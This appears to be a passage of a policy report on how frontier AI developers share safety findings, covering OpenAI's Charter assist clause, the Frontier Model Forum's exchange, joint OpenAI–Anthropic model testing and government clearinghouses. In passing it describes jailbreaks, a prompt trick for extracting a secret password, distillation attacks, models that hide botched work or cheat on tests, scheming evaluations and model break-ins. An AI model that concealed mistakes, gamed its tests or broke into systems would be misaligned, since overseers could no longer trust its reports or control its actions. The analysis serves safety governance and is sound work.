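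If OpenAI's security team found the jailbreak in Case A, and it worked on two competitors' models, the clause would give OpenAI no reason to warn either of them before the trigger. The trigger depends on a forecast about AGI, and a warning that takes minutes to send shouldn't have to wait for that. After the trigger, OpenAI would warn the leader but not the other competitor.

In Case B, OpenAI would give its test for hidden mistakes to the leader. The leader would not have to share its own tests in return, or even say how its model performed.

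The clause could help most in Case C. A company usually hesitates to give away a training method that also improves its product, but a company that has stopped competing has much less to lose. It could send its rival the code and the people who made the method work. But the clause applies only when OpenAI is behind, so OpenAI would not have to share a discovery it made while ahead. For example, the clause does not require OpenAI to tell xAI, whose model cheated far more often, what it did to reduce cheating in GPT-6.2 Astra.

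### Whether OpenAI has dropped the promise

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its original nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions for not objecting to the change. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the corporation to publish the Charter and describes it as containing the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission.

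Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), whose four signatories include a former OpenAI employee, treats the condition as a requirement to adopt the Charter, and concludes that OpenAI has recommitted itself to the assist clause. It quotes a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office who called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", which supports the campaigners' view of what the officials wanted. But the California memorandum uses the word "publish", which does not clearly commit OpenAI to following the Charter.

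In April 2026 OpenAI issued a new set of five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, left out the promise to stop competing and didn't mention the Charter. In the closest passage, he expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which it could do while still competing.

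Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, compared the two documents as if the second had replaced the first, and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter page contradicts this. It still carried the clause in full in August 2026, four months after the new principles came out. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift of emphasis from long-term risk towards economics and politics, which fits the evidence better. (Another AGI clause did apparently end that April. Willison describes a term in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. It had nothing to do with assisting rivals.)

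The omission still matters. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the five new principles guide its work, although under the memorandum that role belongs to the Charter. Altman had promised in April to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he gave no reason for leaving this one out.

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it still held to the promise and to describe its preparations for carrying it out, which the group had also asked about ten months earlier. OpenAI therefore seems to have retained the written promise but done little publicly to show that it would act on it.

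### Whether the conditions have been met

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. It came first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and its models compete closely with OpenAI's. OpenAI's leaders also talk as though the late stage has begun. In October 2026 Altman told employees about three possible endgames for AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. A Chinese summary of that report by 龙 (Long), *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, adds that Altman expected OpenAI to decide within a year which endgame to promote.

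If a rival needs only a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, someone who expects AGI soon could reasonably say that Anthropic already meets the condition. If the rival must have a better-than-even chance of being first, the case is much weaker. Anthropic would have to be more likely to get there first than OpenAI, Google DeepMind and everyone else combined, and on the public evidence no company has that kind of lead.

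OpenAI could also deny that Anthropic qualifies. In November Altman said he didn't know whether Anthropic's development was safe (Katz, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He may well have been right to be unsure, since outsiders see little of what happens inside a frontier developer. But a company can easily avoid a promise that lapses whenever its chief executive doubts a rival's safety practices.

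### Who could enforce it

The Charter doesn't name anyone to judge whether the trigger has been met, so by default OpenAI would decide whether a competitor qualified for its help. The California attorney general could take a dispute about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. If OpenAI took down the Charter, the breach would be fairly clear. If it left the Charter up and ignored the clause, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI had agreed to use these principles. OpenAI could reply that it had agreed only to publish them, and that a court can't enforce an agreement whose terms nobody has written.

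OpenAI might find it easier to edit the clause than to break it. The memorandum requires the nonprofit to give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but has no such rule for changes to the Charter. A rival that expected help probably couldn't sue under the memorandum, because the memorandum's terms apply only to OpenAI and the attorney general.

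The directors' duties provide a better legal argument. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Under the Charter, OpenAI fulfills that mission if its work helps others build beneficial AGI. If stopping competition counts as a safety decision, the directors couldn't refuse merely because shareholders would lose a lot of money. However, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained what "safety and security" covers.

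The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. That power might cover the promise to stop competing, but it is much less clear that the committee could order OpenAI's engineers to help Anthropic.

The people who would have to act also have divided loyalties. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the corporation's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the memorandum. Shareholders can remove some of the corporation's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the board began to give the business away, shareholders might remove directors before it could finish.

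Private lawsuits look unpromising as a way to enforce such a promise, though there is little evidence. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion suit over OpenAI's shift from its original purpose (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). A case about a refusal to assist a rival would depend on different facts.

Not For Private Gain proposes writing the commitment into the corporation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Putting it in the article that states the mission would also make it hard to remove, because the corporation can't amend that article without the nonprofit's written approval. But the present wording would still be vague. A binding version would need an independent judge with access to both companies' models, a trigger that covers a close race, and a list of the help OpenAI must give. It would also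 have to state whether help with safety comes first.

### Whether such a promise is a good idea

The main argument for an assist clause is that it removes a competitor from a dangerous race. In Gan's model of three racing companies, each accepts another month of delay only if the extra month removes about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard. With two companies and all else equal, the threshold falls to about 4.3 points, so each would accept a delay for about half the safety benefit. The calculation doesn't include the effect of the third company's staff and computers, which might speed up the leader they assist.

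An early promise could also make later cooperation easier, because directors can better defend a decision to stop competing if investors and employees have known for years that the company may make it. This works only if the company keeps reminding them, and OpenAI's latest principles do the opposite.

The most serious objection is that the clause would concentrate power. If every trailing company joined the leader, one organisation would control the most powerful technology in the world, and customers and governments would have no alternative. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent such concentration. The argument suits OpenAI's interests, but it is still a good one. The requirement that the leader be "value-aligned" is a weak safeguard, because the leader's values can change after its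 rivals have stopped competing.

The clause may also encourage companies to seek the lead, since a company that gets far enough ahead could expect its competitors to hand over their staff and research. To qualify, the company would have to look safety-conscious, which might lead it to act more safely or only to change its publicity.

The promise has become much harder to keep since OpenAI made it. The 2018 Charter already said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, so the company always planned to compete until the promise took effect. Since then it has acquired investors and plans for a stock market listing. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman said the industry should put egos and competition aside to deal with safety, and hinted at a coordinated plan. A month later, according to Long,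 Altman told employees that OpenAI could not give ground in the competition at present.

### Merger as a form of assistance

A merger would help the leader most, since it would receive the other company's models, computers, staff and unwritten know-how all at once. In Case C, the two companies would have no trade secrets left to protect from each other.

OpenAI came closest to this in November 2023, after its board dismissed Altman. The board approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the two companies, and Amodei declined both, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about a merger, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

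The OpenAI board's approach to Anthropic about a merger was a poor test of the assist clause, because the board was trying to fill a vacancy and had not judged that Anthropic was about to build AGI. In *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, Palazzolo describes the approach as part of an effort to persuade Amodei to become chief executive, and says it was unclear whether the proposal led to serious discussion. The episode does show that a board could consider merging with its closest rival, and that the rival might refuse. The Charter has no provision for a leading developer that doesn't want OpenAI's help.

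One of Altman's three endgames is a larger version of the same idea. According to Long, he called it the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who about ten years ago proposed an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. The institution would combine the main AI companies, or at least their output, and supply new models to the cooperating countries. Altman preferred an international agency that enforces safety standards, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Either plan would require large-scale coordination among companies or governments, whereas OpenAI could in principle begin to honour its own clause alone.

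OpenAI's directors could no longer arrange a merger as informally as they tried to in 2023. Under the memorandum, the corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell material assets or to agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers mergers and takeovers. If the deal would change who controls the corporation, the nonprofit must also give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting. The attorney general can then hire experts to review the deal at the nonprofit's expense.

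## Exchange through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share safety information while continuing to compete, which is a much smaller commitment than merging or promising to step aside. Six companies do this through the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike OpenAI's assist clause, the Forum's exchange is already in use, so it provides some evidence of what rivals will tell each other when the law doesn't require it.

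### Members and mandate

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. In the launch announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they said the Forum would set up "trusted, secure mechanisms" for sharing information about AI risks among companies, governments and others. They also promised to follow responsible disclosure, a cybersecurity practice in which whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*.

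Member fees fund the Forum, and each member has a seat on its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its operating revenue as $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025. Four of the six board members it lists have "policy" or "global affairs" in their job titles, so most of the people who oversee the Forum are not the researchers who would use what it passes on.

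To join the Forum, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. *Our mission* defines these as general-purpose models that outperform all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company about a year behind the leaders could qualify. Under the criteria in *Membership*, an applicant must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and support outside research. It must help fund the Forum for at least three years.

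### The March 2025 agreement

The Forum took 20 months to turn its founders' mandate into a working agreement. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it said it had spent the past year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and arrange legal protection. Meanwhile, it took the easier step of helping to brief researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several ways to jailbreak models and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its products.

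All the members signed the agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who is attacking, how, and what technical traces the attack leaves.
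- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, evaluating models, strengthening safeguards and doing safety research. A recipient may also use the information in "safety-specific model development", for example by generating training data that corrects a known weakness. These limits give a company some assurance that rivals won't use what it shares for commercial gain, though how much depends on whether anyone enforces them.

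The text of the agreement isn't among the documents on the Forum's page about the exchange, *FMF Information Sharing*. Only members could send or receive information when the exchange began, and the Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep that information confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. In its public accounts, the Forum doesn't explain whether each item goes to all six companies or only to those it affects, whether its staff check the item first, or how quickly anyone must pass on an urgent warning. It also doesn't mention a penalty for leaking information, or for receiving it and never contributing any.

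The Frontier Model Forum calls its information-sharing agreement voluntary. In its February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum says the agreement "enables signatories to share". This wording seems to permit sharing rather than require it, and nothing public suggests that a member must disclose anything in particular. The exchange may therefore be weaker than a true club agreement, in which members must share information with each other.

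### What members have shared

In the progress update, the fullest public account of the exchange's first year, the Forum reports that members shared information in all three categories, "from security vulnerabilities and jailbreak repositories to enhanced safety protocols", and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for dual-use prompts, meaning questions about biology or hacking that a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish.

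The update contains no figures, such as the number of items shared, the number each company contributed, or the time a recipient took to fix a flaw. It also doesn't describe any single case from warning to repair. In May the Forum wrote that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", again without an example. The annual report gives the amount of each round of research grants and the number of recipients, but its page on information sharing has no statistics.

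Some secrecy is reasonable because a list of jailbreaks would help attackers, but publishing only the number of jailbreaks and the median time to a fix wouldn't help them. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members receive an urgent warning every week or hardly use the exchange.

The break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would make a good test of the Forum's exchange, since all three companies are members. A warning about such behaviour would probably fall under capabilities of concern, because that category includes model autonomy. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already had a channel through which they could have warned Meta, but whether they did is not public.

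### Keeping regulators out of the exchange

In its May brief, the Forum distinguished three activities that it believes people often confuse. Information sharing is an ongoing, usually voluntary exchange in which everyone both gives and receives. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a defined kind of event, usually because the law requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it.

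The Forum worries most about sharing that triggers a duty to report. If telling competitors about a near miss also obliged a company to report it to a regulator, the company would have a reason to tell them less. The Forum therefore wants voluntary channels to handle near misses and other early warnings, and formal reports to cover only serious, clearly defined incidents. In slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum said it plays no part in mandatory reporting.

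The worry is plausible, since people sometimes admit a mistake to a colleague but not to their boss. But it comes from an organisation that the companies fund. If regulators never see the exchange, they also can't tell whether members are using it, so they have to take the Forum's word that no stronger rule is necessary.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026. He urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum's, before creating new ones, because trusted relationships take time to build (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and on when the public might see information that a company gives the government voluntarily. He also wanted channels to favour a few important signals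 over a large volume of data. He gave no figures on what members had exchanged.

Meserole also testified that the hacking abilities of the newest models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years, so they shouldn't have surprised anyone. He called the surprise a "wake-up call". This is hard to reconcile with his advice, because officials would have seen the trend too if existing channels had kept governments well informed. The Forum's private exchange could hardly have alerted them, since it was open only to members, but its founders had intended from the start that governments would take part.

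### The three cases

The vulnerabilities category is meant for findings like the jailbreak in Case A. The security team could send the pattern to the other members, who could block it before many attackers found it. The team knows the pattern works on two competitors' models. But if one of those belonged to xAI, which isn't a member, the team would have to find another way to warn the company.

A company that receives many jailbreaks also has to decide which to fix first. In November 2026 the Forum released a method for this in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The headline of *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS, the usual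 severity score for software flaws. The first version covers only hacking, so it wouldn't rate a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar scores.

Case B, the test for models that hide their mistakes, only partly fits the agreement. Concealing a botched task is arguably a flaw in a model's "intended functionality", which would make it a vulnerability, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve somebody attacking the model, which doesn't happen in Case B. Capabilities of concern include autonomy, though hiding a mistake is more of a tendency than a capability. The announcement of the agreement also emphasised weapons and serious cyber threats. A researcher could probably justify sending the test, but a cautious company lawyer could probably stop it. A recipient could use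 the test, because evaluating models is one of the permitted uses.

The Forum also spreads tests by paying outsiders to write them. Its founding members and several philanthropists created the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which the Forum has managed since 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use it, and no company had to share a test of its own. The fund could presumably pay for a test of concealed mistakes too, but a company still wouldn't learn what a rival had already discovered by running one.

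The agreement doesn't clearly cover the training method in Case C. Its three categories of shareable information describe things that can go wrong, whereas a better way to reward a coding model is a remedy. The permitted uses mention model development, but they govern what a recipient may do with a warning, not what a sender may share. They would also be hard to apply to a dual-use method, because a recipient could hardly gain the safety benefit without also improving its product.

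If the "enhanced safety protocols" in the progress update are training methods, members have gone further than the three categories suggest. The phrase more likely means procedures, such as rules for how a model should answer a dual-use question about viruses, because the same update mentions practice documents on model outputs. The Forum also writes that members shared "the covered information", meaning information within the three categories. So members have probably shared some remedies, but there is no public evidence that they have shared one like Case C. The Forum says the information goes to teams that are building technical solutions, which suggests that each company still builds its own.

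### Sharing against a common competitor

In 2026 the members used the exchange to address unauthorized distillation, a use that suited their commercial interests unusually well. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model so that it picks up the teacher's abilities. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Forum, describes how others do it without permission. They might ask a model to solve difficult science problems and explain its reasoning, collect the explanations in bulk, and train their own model on them. Or they might ask it to grade answers and explain the grades, which reveals how it judges quality.

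A single company has trouble detecting this because each of these techniques also has innocent uses. A customer who requests thousands of worked solutions may be copying the model or building a tutoring service. Companies that compare suspicious accounts may find a pattern that none could see alone.

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, said the companies had announced the plan and welcomed it as a strong first step.

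There is a safety argument for this. A student model can learn a teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and Meserole told Congress that if the student's developer releases it openly, anyone can misuse it. But the companies also stood to lose business to cheaper copies of their products. Telling a rival about a suspicious account does little to weaken the sender's competitive position, since it doesn't improve the rival's model. It may even help the sender, because a copier blocked by one company can switch to another's model and still end up competing with both.

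The episode is therefore good evidence that fierce rivals can cooperate quickly when their interests coincide. OpenAI and Google had both raised the problem publicly in mid-February, and the exchange was under way within two months. Comparing this with the 20 months before the 2025 agreement is a little unfair, because the legal groundwork existed by 2026. But the episode is poor evidence that rivals would share a method that improves one another's products. The jailbreak repositories are a better sign of goodwill, since a company that warns a rival about a jailbreak spares it an embarrassment, though the sender gives up little by doing so.

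Sharing may not be enough to stop the copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, which argues for government intervention, calls the industry's own defences necessary but insufficient.

### Testing each other's models

The clearest public exchange of safety findings happened outside the Forum, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the tests would measure how the models themselves behaved.

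In one test, OpenAI (2025) put a password in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose lines began with the letters of the password. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, and Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason before answering.

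Anthropic's tests found no serious misalignment in any model. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Claude models were more cautious but also flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions.

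These results don't support a ranking. Human testers had developed some of the trick conversations against OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI replayed them word for word on Claude, which probably made Claude look better. Automatic graders also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak scenario Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for these errors. Anthropic cautioned that the science of such evaluations was far from mature.

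The exercise passed on a modest amount of knowledge. OpenAI wrote that it was already working on most of the weaknesses Anthropic found, though a few tests covered areas it had given less priority, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". Confirmation from a competitor is still useful, because a company's own testers may share its blind spots. Because both companies published their findings, neither could hide an awkward result. But neither had to explain how it trained its models, so the exercise offers no precedent for sharing the method in Case C.

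The joint testing also depended on continued goodwill. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, a digest of the Techzine article, reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use.

### The September 2026 talks

OpenAI announced its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 15 September 2026. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the work had been under way for several weeks. Claims Journal reported that he compared the collaboration to airlines helping each other with safety, and said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver. He gave no example of a finding or method the companies had exchanged.

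The talks probably overlapped with plans for a new industry body. Two days earlier, The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing one before Amodei publicly called for coordination. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027.

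*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They modeled the proposed authority, whose name is still tentative, on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

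None of those functions is the exchange of safety methods. Common standards could still spread some knowledge, because a company that has to run a particular test learns that the test exists and what it looks for. That would help most in Case B. The standards might also make members act on what they learn, which the Forum's exchange does not do. FINRA can fine and expel firms, but the companies have not yet set out what powers their own authority would have.

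### Criticisms of the Forum

Critics suspected the Forum of serving its members' political interests from the start. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, wrote on the day it launched that it might be the first true AI lobby. The Forum replies that it has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures. He endorsed no bill, but he did advise lawmakers to build on existing channels. That approach suits the companies that fund him, even if he gave the advice sincerely.

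The Forum is also less open to outsiders than it once planned to be. A 2024 version of *Our mission* promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI ecosystem. The later version mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives. The Forum has good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, since people share sensitive information only with those they trust and a large audience for jailbreaks would be dangerous. But that doesn't explain why a few independent advisers, bound by confidentiality, couldn't review the exchange and report on how well it works.

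The exchange is voluntary, which is harder to judge. Its defenders can say that a company under compulsion would send only enough to satisfy the rule and keep the interesting part to itself. That may be true of hunches and half-finished research, but the argument is much weaker for a working jailbreak that affects a competitor's model, which a company can identify easily and send in minutes. A member that withheld one would break no public rule, and probably nobody outside the company would find out.

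The most damaging gap is that none of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) belongs to the Forum. The entry requirements help explain this, since a company with a poor safety record would struggle to meet them. They protect members from sharing secrets with a careless competitor, but they also exclude the companies that might have the most to learn. DeepSeek is even a target of the exchange, because Anthropic and OpenAI have accused it of distilling their models.

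The Forum accepts that the exchange should include non-members. In February 2026 it planned a pilot with them, starting with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on the expansion. It hasn't said whether a company with a weak safety record could join the pilot. There is a good case for sharing threat information with such a company, because a jailbreak warning protects the public whichever company receives it.

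## Government clearinghouses and legal duties to share

A government broker could reach companies outside the Frontier Model Forum, such as xAI. In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let US officials examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Unlike an industry body, a government can also compel companies to share, with or without a broker.

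### The five steps of a clearinghouse

A company submits a finding to a clearinghouse, which verifies it, removes identifying or commercial detail, decides who may receive it, and tracks whether the recipients use it. One example of such a finding is the jailbreak in Case A, which works on the sender's model and two competitors' models.

A clearinghouse can share a jailbreak only after a company's security team reports it. If reporting is voluntary, the company's lawyers will ask whether an admission about its own model could be used in a later lawsuit or investigation, and the company may decide not to report. If reporting is compulsory, the clearinghouse will receive more, but much of it will be trivial material that companies send to protect themselves.

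Next, the broker tries the jailbreak on the models concerned. It needs access to them and someone qualified to judge whether the answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Recipients will learn to ignore the broker's warnings if it skips this check, but attackers may find the jailbreak first if the check takes two weeks. The broker could reasonably send threat warnings at once, marked as unverified, and check them afterwards. That would be a bad rule for training methods, because a recipient could use weeks of computing time on one that doesn't work.

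Anonymity is hard to provide in such a small industry. An airline's near-miss report could have come from any of dozens of airlines, but a frontier developer's report could have come from perhaps five companies, and a detail about the product may reveal which one. The broker can remove more details, but the recipient may need them to reproduce the problem.

The broker then has to choose whom to tell. It could tell only the two companies whose models are vulnerable, which limits leaks but misses any company it hasn't tested. It could tell everyone, including companies with poor security. A government broker may also have a reason to tell nobody. The National Security Agency (NSA), which attacks foreign computer systems as well as defending American ones, used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling Microsoft. After someone stole and leaked the agency's tool for exploiting the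 flaw, the 2017 WannaCry attack used it to disable computers in British hospitals.

Finally, the broker should check whether the recipients fixed the problem. It can ask them or, better, run the jailbreak again. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are using and requires federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline. It can't require this of private companies, and most brokers can't require it of anyone.

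The clearinghouse in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 has a narrower purpose. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes it as an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It isn't clear that it would accept a flaw in an AI model such as a jailbreak that yields instructions for a pathogen. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had also proposed a sharing centre for AI, but this was for security threats to critical infrastructure.

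### How banks share warnings

The sharing centre in the Action Plan follows a model from cybersecurity. In 1998 a directive from President Clinton encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC. The financial industry's ISAC, set up the next year, now serves roughly 5,000 firms. A bank that notices a new fraud campaign sends in the attackers' internet addresses, the wording of their emails and the digital fingerprints of any malicious files. Analysts at the centre check these and pass them to other banks, which can then block the same attackers.

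ISACs use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to control who sees an item. Red means only the named recipients may see it. Amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them tell the wider community, and clear lets them tell anyone. An AI clearinghouse could adopt these labels unchanged. The jailbreak in Case A would probably be labeled red until every affected company had blocked it.

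Government brokers have had more trouble attracting contributions. In 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security launched a system that automatically passes technical indicators of cyberattacks between companies and agencies. Many organisations signed up to receive them, but *Nextgov* reported in 2018 that only six outside the federal government were sending any. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal contributor stopped sending them. A clearinghouse for frontier AI would have only a handful of contributors, so it could fail in the same way if one or two stopped sharing.

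These systems also depend on politicians. The 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, because Congress didn't renew it in time. The ISAC for state and local governments lost its federal funding that September and had to start charging its members.

### How airlines pool near misses

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which acts as a broker and doesn't regulate airlines. NASA has received about two million reports, and it removes the names before anyone else sees them. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Pilots might well say nothing if they had to report directly to the FAA. The Forum makes the same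 argument for keeping regulators out of its own exchange.

Airlines pool their data through a second system, called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which the FAA started in 2007 and the non-profit MITRE operates. The FAA says the member airlines operate about 99% of US commercial airline flights. They contribute recordings from their aircraft and reports from their staff, on the understanding that nobody will use these to punish them. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the industry average without seeing any competitor's figure.

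This arrangement would suit Case B. Each developer could run the test for hidden mistakes on its own models and send the broker the result. The developer would then learn whether its models hid mistakes more often than average, without having to show the other companies an embarrassing result. However, with only five or six companies, the average reveals a good deal about each one's result. If four out of five companies share their results with each other, they can calculate the fifth company's result exactly.

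Pooled data helps only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these they were much closer. Evidence of the danger had been in the data for more than three years, but helicopters kept using the route.

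### Whether a safety method could travel the same way

Both industries mainly share warnings and records of what went wrong, but aviation also shares some remedies. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a group of airlines, manufacturers, unions and officials, studies the causes of accidents and agrees on fixes that its members adopt voluntarily, such as better pilot training or equipment that warns of high ground ahead. The team set out to reduce the risk of dying on a US commercial flight by 80% in ten years. The risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, though newer aircraft and regulation also contributed.

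That is encouraging for proposals to share safety methods, but frontier developers are comparable to Boeing and Airbus, not to airlines. Airlines buy aircraft and warning equipment from the same few suppliers, so a supplier that invents a better device wants to sell it to all of them. Boeing and Airbus both take part in joint safety work, but neither has to share its wing design methods with the other.

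American nuclear operators come closer to sharing methods. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experts to inspect each plant and spread good practice, such as how other plants solved the same problem. But most of these operators were regional monopolies at the time, so a plant couldn't use the advice to take another's customers, whereas the method in Case C would help a rival take customers from the developer that shared it.

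A clearinghouse could still make use of Case C without sending the method to anyone. It could test the method on a small model of its own, then tell the other developers that someone has a technique that reduces test tampering by a certain amount without making the model less useful. That might persuade them to look for the technique or offer to buy it. The sender would lose some of its lead, but much less than if it had handed over the code.

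### What a sharing duty would have to settle

A legal duty to share would require more of developers than a clearinghouse alone. But a court couldn't apply a rule that said only that developers must share their safety breakthroughs. Someone would first have to settle what counts as a breakthrough, who decides, when developers must share it, who receives it, whether recipients pay, and what the penalty is for not sharing.

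The first of these, defining a breakthrough, is the hardest. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A breakthrough is harder to define because it depends on a judgement about how much a discovery will matter, while an incident is at least an event that somebody can point to.

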